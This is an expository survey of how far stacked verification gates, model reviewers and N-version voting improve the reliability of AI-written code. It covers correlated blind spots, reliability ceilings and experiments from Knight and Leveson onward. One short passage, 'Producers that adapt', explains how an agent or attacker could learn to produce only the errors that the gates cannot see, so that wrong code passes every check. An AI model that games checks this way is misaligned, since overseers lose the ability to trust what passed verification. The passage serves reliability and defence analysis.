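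Another method doesn't assume that beliefs about the two channels are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarize a result from Littlewood and Povyakalo as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a team is 95% confident that P_A is below 10^−4 and 90% confident that P_B is below 10^−4, it can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^−8. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, as they do for a chain of premises.

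A simple guard can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 reset part of the aircraft's electronics because it received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. A perfect guard for port 23 would likewise block an urgent repair that needed that port.

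### Arguments with two legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider two separate arguments, or "legs", for the same claim. For the packet filter, the claim could be that it mishandles fewer than one packet in 1,000. One leg is a set of tests, and the other is a proof that the filter meets its specification.

If the filter handles 4,603 randomly chosen packets without a failure, the tests support the claim with 99% confidence, provided that the packets resemble real traffic. If the team is only 99% sure that they do, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2% in the worst case. More tests of the same kind can't bring that worst-case doubt below 1%, because they depend on the same assumption about traffic.

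A second leg, in this case a proof, can help because it depends on a different assumption, that the specification is right. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the testing leg has another 10% doubt because the number of tests is limited. Testing alone gives 81% confidence, and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent. But if the assumptions are always true or false together, the combined confidence is still 90%, so testing adds nothing.

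They think the assumptions are unlikely to be independent, because finding that one is false suggests that the team doesn't understand the system well. For example, if one engineer writes both the filter's specification and the expected test results, a misunderstanding about fragmented packets would affect both.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model this link between the specification and the tests. In one plausible example, adding a second leg of argument cuts the doubt to a third. But they also find cases where a second leg that fully supports the claim lowers overall confidence.

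A long run of passing tests shows how this could happen. A filter that mishandles one packet in 2,000 satisfies the claim but has only about a 10% chance of handling all 4,603 test packets correctly. If the program that judges the results is broken and never reports a failure, any filter will pass. A perfect score can therefore be a sign that the judging program is broken. If that program was based on the same specification as the proof, the team has reason to doubt the proof too. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals happen in real assessments.

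### Composition theorems for AI pipelines

Two proposals from 2026 apply composition to systems that include a language model. In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) asks when a team can change one part of a code-writing system, such as a prompt's wording, without changing the whole system's behavior. He treats the system as a series of random steps that turn a prompt into a specification, then code, then a verdict.

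His main theorem assumes that each step treats equivalent inputs in equivalent ways. Two equivalent prompts then have the same chance of leading to any final outcome that the chosen definition of equivalence can distinguish, including acceptance of the code. When the steps are only approximately consistent, the discrepancies add up. For example, if rewording a prompt changes the intended specification 2% of the time, and code generation and checking each add a discrepancy of up to 1%, the chance of acceptance can change by at most 4 percentage points.

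This shows that the system is consistent but not that its code is correct, since a checker that accepts everything is also consistent. Priami's separate theorem for correctness states that if the checker is sound and only accepted code can get through, all code that gets through meets its specification, however unreliable the model is. This is the usual argument for a sound gate that code cannot bypass.

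"Equivalent" can also mean different things at different steps. A program that returns a sorted copy of a list and one that sorts the original list in place return the same result, but only the first leaves the original unchanged. The theorem applies to a series of steps only if neighboring steps use the same definition.

Priami demonstrated the theory on six handwritten sorting programs, which he ran on all 121 lists of up to four items drawn from −1, 0 and 1. He also checked the bounds in 20,000 random trials and found no violations. But he chose the probabilities for the prompts and programs himself and didn't test a language model, so nobody yet knows how large the discrepancies are in a real system.

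Measuring them could take many samples. Suppose a team sorts a model's programs into five categories and wants to compare two prompts to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 30,000 samples from each prompt would be enough by Priami's formula. The result would cover only the prompts tested, while his theorem requires a limit that holds for every pair of equivalent prompts.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* has a theorem about how much an input can change before it might alter a system's final decision. Each stage has a gain, which limits how much it can magnify a change, and a margin, which is how much change it can tolerate. To find the limit on the original input, we divide each stage's margin by the gains of all the stages before it and take the smallest result. Suppose three stages have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first two have gains of 2 and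 3:

```
smallest of:  0.5,  0.6 / 2,  0.9 / (2 × 3)  =  0.15
```

An input change smaller than 0.15 can't alter the decision if the stated gains and margins are correct for every input the system may receive. Lean has checked the proof for two stages, but the version for any number of stages has only been specified so far. Like Priami's main theorem, this result concerns stability, so a system could satisfy it and still give the same wrong answer every time.

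The paper reports four pilot studies. Each tested one kind of certificate, and none measured the limit for a whole pipeline. One pilot tested certificates for the actions of AI agents, which could act only if Lean confirmed that certain conditions held. The certificates blocked 67% of the unsafe actions the researchers had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked no harmless actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the stated conditions didn't cover them.

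## How much does another gate add when the gates share blind spots?

A team that wants more assurance about its packet filter will often add another gate like the ones it already has, such as a second model reviewer or another batch of generated tests. How much this helps depends on whether the new gate catches errors that the old ones miss. If the gates err independently, a few mediocre gates can make the accepted code very reliable. If they share blind spots, the first gate catches most of the errors that any of them would catch, and adding more gates may never raise reliability past a certain level.

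### Independent gates multiply the odds

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the formula for independent gates. Suppose 55% of the filters an agent writes are correct, and a gate accepts 80% of correct filters and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 filters, the gate accepts 440 of the 550 correct ones and 90 of the 450 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted filters are correct. Aksu calls this share the reliability.

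The calculation is simpler in odds, the number of correct filters for each wrong one. The odds are 550/450, or 1.22, before the gate and 440/90, or 4.89, after it, so the gate has multiplied them by four. This follows from Bayes' rule:

```
P(correct | accepted)     P(accepted | correct)     P(correct)
---------------------  =  ---------------------  ×  ----------
P(wrong | accepted)       P(accepted | wrong)       P(wrong)
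```

The middle fraction is the gate's true-accept rate (the share of good code it accepts) divided by its false-accept rate, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. A second gate multiplies the odds again by its own ratio if its verdicts are independent of the first gate's, both among correct filters and among wrong ones. In Aksu's example, two such gates bring the reliability to 95.1% and five bring it to 99.92%. The five gates also reject two-thirds of the correct filters, because only 0.8^5, or 33%, pass all of them.

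The ratio is a quick way to compare gates. The strictest test set in the SWEPatchTest study accepted about 50% of correct patches and 11% of wrong ones, so passing it multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 4.4. A gate that accepts correct and wrong code equally often has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. A sound check has an infinite ratio for the property it covers.

Independence is hard to achieve when the gates examine the same thing. Aksu also proves that combining checks based on the same evidence can't produce a better decision than the best one that evidence allows. Aksu leaves the theory of gates that are neither independent nor identical as an open problem.

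### Why the next gate misses the same errors

In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026), an independent researcher, offers a simple theory for such gates. It drops the assumption that a gate is equally likely to accept every wrong program. A reviewer, for example, might nearly always notice a missing length check but rarely notice two fields in the wrong order. The theory therefore gives each wrong program its own false-accept rate, which is the same for every gate in the family.

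Suppose that 80% of wrong filters contain an obvious error, which each gate misses 15% of the time, and the other 20% contain a subtle one, which each gate misses 90% of the time. These figures are invented. The average false-accept rate is 30%. Here is what happens to 1,000 wrong filters:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of arrivals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first gate | 800 | 200 | |
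| After one gate | 120 | 180 | 30% |
| After two gates | 18 | 162 | 60% |
| After three gates | 2.7 | 145.8 | 82.5% |

The second gate is as good as the first, but it lets through 60% of the wrong filters it receives instead of 30%, because the first gate has already removed most of the obvious errors and left mainly subtle ones. The measured false-accept rate of 30% was correct for fresh filters but is too low for filters that have already passed the first gate.

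The general formula needs only one more step. If a wrong filter has a false-accept rate of a, then k gates all accept it with probability a^k, because Han assumes that the verdicts are independent once a is known. Averaging a^k over all wrong filters gives a number called the k-th moment, m_k. If correct filters always pass and a share p of the original filters is correct, the reliability after k gates is:

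```
p / (p + (1 − p) × m_k)
```

If every error has the same false-accept rate, m_k is that rate to the power k, and the formula reduces to Aksu's. If the rates vary, m_k is larger than the average rate to the power k for any k above 1, just as the average of the squares of varying numbers is greater than the square of their average. Assuming independence therefore overstates reliability for every gate after the first.

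The correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong filter measures how far they are from independence:

```
correlation = (m_2 − m_1²) / (m_1 × (1 − m_1))
```

The correlation between the gates is 0 when every error is equally hard to catch, and 1 when the gates always accept some errors and always reject the rest. Running the same deterministic static analyzer twice gives a correlation of 1, so the second run catches no additional errors.

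In Han's main example, half the candidates are correct, the average false-accept rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.3. That makes m_2 equal to 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.153. Going beyond two gates requires an assumption about how the false-accept rates are distributed. Han uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here 0.7 and 1.63. The results are:

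| Gates | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 | False-accept rate of the last gate on the errors that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

With five gates, 4.7% of the accepted code is wrong, about 20 times the share predicted under independence. With ten gates, it is about 3,000 times the predicted share. It would take about 37 gates from this family to make 99.8% of accepted code correct, the level predicted for five independent gates. Once there are many gates, doubling their number cuts failures only to about a third, whereas under independence adding a single gate would cut them to slightly less than a third.

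These numbers are most useful for choosing a second gate. A second gate from the same family raises the reliability from 76.9% to 86.7%. An independent gate with the same average false-accept rate raises it to 91.7%, more than adding two gates from the same family would. If the first reviewer is a language model, a weaker but unrelated check could improve reliability more than another copy of the same model.

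Correlation can also increase the number of gates worth paying for. If a correct result is worth 1,000 times the cost of running one gate, the team should stop after six gates under independence, at 99.9%. With Han's correlation, it should continue to 15 because enough errors remain to justify the cost, but it reaches only 99.0%.

### The blind-spot ceiling

The Beta distribution in this example still allows reliability to approach 100%, because each gate has some chance of catching any given error. Now suppose that 5% of errors are undetectable by every gate in the family, perhaps because every reviewer comes from a model that misapplies the same rule about fragmented packets.

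Start with 1,000 correct filters and 1,000 wrong ones, and suppose again that correct filters always pass. However many gates the team adds, the 50 wrong filters with invisible errors get through. Even if the gates catch all the others, the reliability is at most:

```
1,000 / (1,000 + 50) = 95.2%
```

In general, if a share c of errors is invisible to every gate, m_k never falls below c, and the cascade can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1/c. For c = 5%, that is a factor of 20, no matter how many gates there are. The result therefore also depends on the starting point. If the agent gets 90% of its filters right before any checks, this family of gates can raise that to at most 99.4%. If it gets only 10% right, the limit is 69%.

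Even a mediocre check from outside the family can raise the limit, which adding reviewers from the same family can't do. If the outside check catches half of the errors the family can't detect, 25 remain instead of 50, and the limit rises from 95.2% to 97.6%.

### When another gate makes things worse

So far, the gates in Han's model have accepted all correct code. Real gates refuse some of it, and the refusals can be systematic. For example, a reviewer may often object to safe filters written in an unusual style. If several gates share this tendency, each one removes more of the correct code.

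Han therefore gives correct programs their own distribution of acceptance rates. In the second example, the wrong programs are the same as before, and a gate accepts correct ones 67% of the time on average. The table starts with 1,000 programs of each kind:

| Gates | Correct programs left | Wrong programs left | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
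| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five gates and then falls. The sixth gate accepts 76.5% of the correct programs that reach it and 77.7% of the wrong ones, so it slightly lowers the odds that an accepted program is correct. If the gates were independent, reliability would keep rising toward 100%, because on average a gate accepts correct programs more than twice as often as wrong ones when no earlier gate has filtered them.

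Another gate helps if and only if, among programs that have passed the earlier gates, it accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. A designer can check this by measuring both acceptance rates on those programs.

After enough gates, the only programs left are those that almost always pass, so the effect of further gates depends on them. If correct programs become scarce faster than wrong ones as acceptance rates approach 100%, more gates eventually lower reliability. If wrong programs become scarce faster, more gates eventually raise it, and if both become scarce at the same rate, reliability levels off.

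Suppose, in a simpler case, that each gate has a 90% chance of accepting a correct filter, and that 5% of wrong filters have errors no gate can detect. If we start with 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong filters, about 52 correct and 50 wrong ones remain after 28 gates. Reliability is then about 51%, almost back to the initial 50%.

If an agent keeps generating new candidates until one passes, and each has the same chance of being correct, replacing the rejected ones doesn't change the proportion of correct code among accepted candidates. Aksu derives the odds law for this kind of retry loop, and the formula still includes the true-accept rate. Han's suggestion that false rejections only take extra time in such a loop therefore doesn't follow.

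There is little evidence that real gates do this kind of harm. Han cites studies in which language models lowered their accuracy by correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. But a model that revises its answer can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which a gate that only accepts or rejects code can't do. The decline after five gates is a mathematical possibility, and it starts that early only because the gate rejects a third of correct code.

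### Estimating the correlation

A team can estimate the correlation without knowing why the gates make the same mistakes. Han proposes a procedure for a reviewer whose verdict can vary from one run to the next, as a language model's often does:

1. Collect wrong programs written by the same agent whose work the gate will check.
2. Run the reviewer at least twice on each program, without showing it the earlier verdict.
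3. Count how often it accepts each program.

Suppose a team has 1,000 wrong filters and asks the reviewer for two verdicts on each. The reviewer accepts 153 filters both times, 294 once and 553 never. That makes 600 acceptances in 2,000 verdicts, so m_1 is 0.30. The reviewer accepts 15.3% of the filters twice, so m_2 is 0.153. The correlation is then (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.30, as in Han's example.

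Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation and predict how well two gates would work, but not how well ten would, because many different distributions have the same first two moments. For ten gates, the team needs either ten verdicts on each error or an assumption about the distribution's shape.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose the odds that the code is correct start out even, and 10% of errors are hard to catch. If every gate always misses those errors, reliability can't exceed 91%. If each gate accepts them 97% of the time, reliability can approach 100% as gates are added. A reviewer in the second case would accept one of these errors five times in a row with probability 0.97^5, or 86%, so the two cases look almost the same after five verdicts. Over 50 verdicts the probability drops to 22%, and the difference becomes clear.

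The wrong programs have to be ones the agent wrote. Deliberately broken programs, like those Tan used to test the wing-spar gate, can show that a gate works, but the reviewer may find them much easier to catch than the agent's usual mistakes. Han cites a study in which 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they could correct the same errors when someone else presented them. Han also cites work showing that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a team should measure again when it changes the agent.

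Collecting the errors introduces a bias that is difficult to remove. The team can include only programs it knows are wrong, so another check must have caught them. If that check shares the reviewers' blind spots, the errors that both miss never enter the sample and the estimated ceiling is too high. Han suggests using tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as code with unit tests. But the SWE-Proof study showed that unit tests miss some errors, so formal specifications or careful human review would be a better source of known errors where a team has the resources for them.

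Han has tested the estimates only on simulated data. In one experiment with 4,000 simulated errors, the estimated correlation was 0.274 with two verdicts per error, compared with a true value of 0.30, and almost exact with three or more. In another, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per error and predicted 95.4% reliability after five gates, compared with a true value of 95.3%. These tests show that the method works when the model's assumptions hold, but not that real reviewers satisfy those assumptions. As of July 2026, Han's measurements on real systems were still in progress.

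### Combining unlike checks

The most restrictive assumption is that one hidden number describes how hard an error is for every gate. Han calls the gates exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two doesn't change the probabilities. This assumption is exact for independent runs of one reviewer and plausible for several reviewers built on similar models. It doesn't fit a cascade with a type checker, a fuzzer and a proof checker, since an error that is hard for one may be easy for another. It also rules out negative correlation, so gates in the model can never do better together than independent gates would.

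Reliability researchers reached the same mathematics while studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions written independently are unlikely to fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would. Some inputs are harder than others for every team, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next version is more likely to fail too.

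They illustrate this with two coins. Depending on the conditions, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and both conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26. The coins don't affect each other, but they share the conditions. In general, for two versions drawn from the same population:

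```
P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs
```

Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means every input is equally hard. Even a small variance can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. To get the system's failure rate below one in a billion, five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but the system needs 17. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures in an experiment with AI agents, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

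The formula describes an average over the pairs of programs that such teams might write. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs. Similarly, two particular reviewers may share fewer blind spots than their family's correlation suggests, but a team can only find this out by testing them on the same errors.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or design techniques. What is hard for one team may then be easy for the other. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the two models side by side. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard and negative if each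 finds easy what the other finds hard:

```
P(both fail) = (average for A) × (average for B) + covariance of A and B
```

If the covariance is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

A verification cascade applies several checks to one program, rather than using several versions of the program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the same formulas apply, with faults in place of inputs and checks in place of versions. Repeating one procedure never does better than independence would imply, and does worse whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. Two different procedures can do better than independence would imply.

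In this invented example, a filter is as likely to be correct as wrong before any gate checks it. Half of wrong filters have memory errors and half have logic errors. A static analyzer misses 10% of the memory errors and 50% of the logic errors, or 30% overall. The team can add one of three gates, each of which also misses 30% overall.

| Second gate | Misses memory errors | Misses logic errors | Wrong filters that pass both gates | Reliability |
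|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar analyzer | 10% | 50% | 13% | 88.5% |
| A gate equally good at both | 30% | 30% | 9% | 91.7% |
| Tests aimed at logic errors | 50% | 10% | 5% | 95.2% |

All three gates look equally good when tested alone. A pair that includes the gate with the opposite strengths does better than it would if its two gates were independent, and about as well as five gates do in Han's correlated example.

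Littlewood and colleagues admit that separately written programs are unlikely to fail in such complementary ways. They find complementary failures more plausible for checks, because designers can choose procedures that target different kinds of fault. They also expect the necessary quantities to be easier to estimate for checks. Popov and Littlewood describe the model for separately written programs as mainly conceptual, since it is hard to measure how difficult every possible input is.

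The same caution applies to code from language models. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied both classical models to large collections of AI-written programs. They conclude that language models can supply different programs cheaply, but that the programs' failures are still correlated.

Different kinds of checks can still share a blind spot, such as a misread requirement. If such misreadings account for 1% of errors and the code has even odds of being correct before checking, its reliability after passing every check can't exceed 99.0%, however well the checks complement each other otherwise.

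### Producers that adapt

These calculations assume a fixed mix of errors, but an agent that trains against the gates or an attacker who studies them will change that mix. If 5% of ordinary errors are invisible to a family of gates, an agent that learns to make only those errors will get all of its wrong code through. The cascade then adds nothing, because the ceiling falls from 95.2% to the original 50%.

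Aksu handles this case by replacing a gate's average false-accept rate with the highest rate that any producer could achieve. If a producer can make wrong code pass as often as correct code, the gate's ratio is 1, whatever it was on ordinary errors. Han's correlation comes from a sample of past errors, so it can't provide this worst-case rate.

Complementary gates offer some protection against an attacker who can choose the kind of error but not the specific flaw. Such an attacker would choose logic errors against the two similar analyzers in the example, and 25% of them would pass both. If the gates were the analyzer and the logic tests instead, only 5% of either kind of error would pass both. The protection disappears if the attacker finds a particular flaw that both gates miss.

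## How independent are the available checks in practice?

Experiments are needed to find out how often real checks miss the same errors, and the first large experiment tested whole programs rather than checks. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

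Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written programs, each of which had passed 200 random tests, on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 inputs with joint failures.

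Keeping the programmers apart didn't prevent shared faults, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Some of the faults came from a weak grasp of mathematics, so a better specification wouldn't have prevented them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

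Majority voting still reduced failures a lot. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and three programs voting together failed on about 40. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed on about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

Several proponents of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the students had worked casually on a small problem, with too little testing. They also said UCLA's own experiment, with six programs in six languages, gave different results. It found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

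Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, which harms the vote just as much. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for that experiment and, as far as they could find, had never tested for independence. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. Knight and Leveson answered the charge of casual work by pointing out that the students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had reported a failure rate.

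A replication did more to settle the matter than any of these arguments. A NASA-led group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). The paper's co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

Knight and Leveson concluded that, for their problem, calculations based on independence were too optimistic, but they never claimed that voting doesn't work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

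### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which has renewed the question of whether such versions fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The prompts gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

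The first analysis compared pairs of programs. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they will share two failures on average by chance (4 × 5 / 10). About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

They then measured how much voting gains from a group of three or five programs. The calculation has three steps:

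1. Work out how often the group's members are correct individually, meaning that they pass every test for the problem.
2. Work out how often the group's majority answer is correct on every test.
3. Work out how often it would be correct if each program failed as many tests as it really did, but independently and at random.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that voting achieved:

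```
(actual group − average member) / (independent group − average member)
```

Suppose the members are correct 80% of the time on average, an independent group would be correct 90% of the time, and the real group manages 84%. Voting has then achieved 4 of a possible 10 points, or 0.4. These are the real results:

| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
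| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model matters most, and rewording the prompt hardly matters. Asking a model for a creative solution mostly gets the same mistakes back.

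Five-way voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Combined with the 0.44 in the table, this suggests that independence would have given roughly 0.95. The absolute figures need some caution because the paper's counts imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.88. Averaging by problem instead of by program may explain part of the gap.

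The choice of models within a mixed group also makes a big difference. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models did worse with five-way voting than its average member did alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself, so adding the other models to the best one would have gained nothing.

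Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

The study left out the largest models of its time and used contest problems, which are much tidier than ordinary software. The researchers consider these problems a best case for independence because their specifications leave little room for shared misreadings. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same analysis on large projects.

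The 0.44 doesn't apply directly to a cascade, because a vote fails when most of the programs are wrong, while a cascade fails only when every gate accepts the bad code. The results are most relevant to gates in which a model has to work out the right answer. A model that writes the expected output for a test is in effect writing another version of the program, and will probably make mistakes in the same places.

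### Tests and model judges

Model-written tests do seem to have this weakness. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 50 tests, including expected outputs, for each of a large set of contest problems. Many of the expected outputs were wrong. Model-written solutions also passed the models' tests much more easily than the official tests.

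The same researchers took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark whose tests a model helps to generate, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. The researchers also report that models' errors cluster more tightly than human errors. Part of their case is that model-written tests miss many human bugs, but this matters less for a gate that checks only AI-written code.

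Tests written by people can also catch a smaller share of wrong programs as the model writing the code improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as a gate, and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by ability almost matched the ranking by false-accept rate, with a correlation of 0.97. The pattern was nearly as strong across ten models on a second set of tasks.

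A likely reason is that a weak model's errors break the program on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining errors appear only in rare cases. If the tests accept all correct programs, passing them multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 67 for Vicuna-7B, but only by about 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's passing code may still be more reliable, because more of its code was correct before testing. But a team that measured its tests on an old model's errors and then upgraded the model would badly overestimate how much passing them improves those odds. GPT-4o is now an old model too, and these figures don't show how much further the pass rate for incorrect programs has risen since.

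The problem is easier to fix in checks that give a score than in tests that only pass or fail, because the pass mark can be adjusted. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which score answers, on mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each of the two models so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger one, about what chance would give.

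Language models acting as judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had accepted answers independently at that rate, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by six or more.

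Adding judges therefore helped very little on these problems. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and let through slightly more correct ones. So extra judges can help, but a team has to measure whether they do on its own kind of task. A cascade that required all eight judges to accept would stop more wrong answers than a majority vote does, but it would also refuse more correct ones.

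### Does a reviewer repeat the author's misreading?

Many teams now use one copy of a model to review code that another copy wrote. Zietsman (2026) argues that this is circular unless the reviewer also has a specification. Without one, the reviewer can't compare the code with what the user wanted. If it learned from the same data as the model that wrote the code, it will probably make the same wrong assumption about the user's intent and find the code reasonable.

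Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude reviewed every function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude caught all of them every time. In the second, the code broke a convention from a particular profession. Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never noticed that an interest-rate function used the wrong kind of interpolation, because the code looked normal to anyone who didn't know the bond market convention.

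The third experiment used four reviewers and five new bugs. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer caught the bug:

| What the planted bug concerned | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day starts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
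| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft bug swapped the two reserve times, so jets had to carry 45 minutes of reserve fuel instead of 30. In all five runs, Claude gave the swapped figures as the official rule. Gemini had learned the correct rule and caught the bug every time. None of the four models had learned the medical coding rule, so adding reviewers from other companies would not have helped catch that bug.

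These results support a narrower claim than Zietsman's, that reviewers miss violations of rules they don't know and that several models can be ignorant of the same rule. They don't show that a reviewer repeats its own family's errors, because the bugs were planted rather than mistakes the author had made naturally. The table even provides slight evidence against this. Claude and Codex come from different companies and had identical results, while Amazon Q runs on a model from the Claude family and missed a bug that Claude caught every time. Five bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but using a reviewer from a different company clearly doesn't guarantee different blind spots.

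In a study that Han cites, 14 open models missed errors in their own work that they could correct in someone else's, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the misses. A fresh copy of the model might therefore catch some of these errors if it is shown the code as someone else's work, but it wouldn't catch violations of a rule that the model never learned.

### Evidence from combined reviewers

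The main evidence on the other side comes from CodeX-Verify, the set of four checkers that Rajan tested in 2025. One looks for logic errors, one for security holes, one for slow code and one for poor style. Rajan calls them agents, but they are rule-based static analyzers, so we can infer little from the results about language models as reviewers.

Besides the full set's 76.1% detection rate and 50% false-alarm rate, Rajan reports results for all 15 combinations on 29 of the 99 samples. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one checker to 72.4% with four. This sounds like strong support for combining checks, but the average for one checker is low because three of the four caught almost nothing alone. The checker for logic errors did nearly all the work:

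| Checkers | Bugs caught, out of 24 | Correct programs flagged, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic errors only | 19 | 2 |
| Logic errors and slow code | 20 | 2 |
| All four | 18 | 2 |

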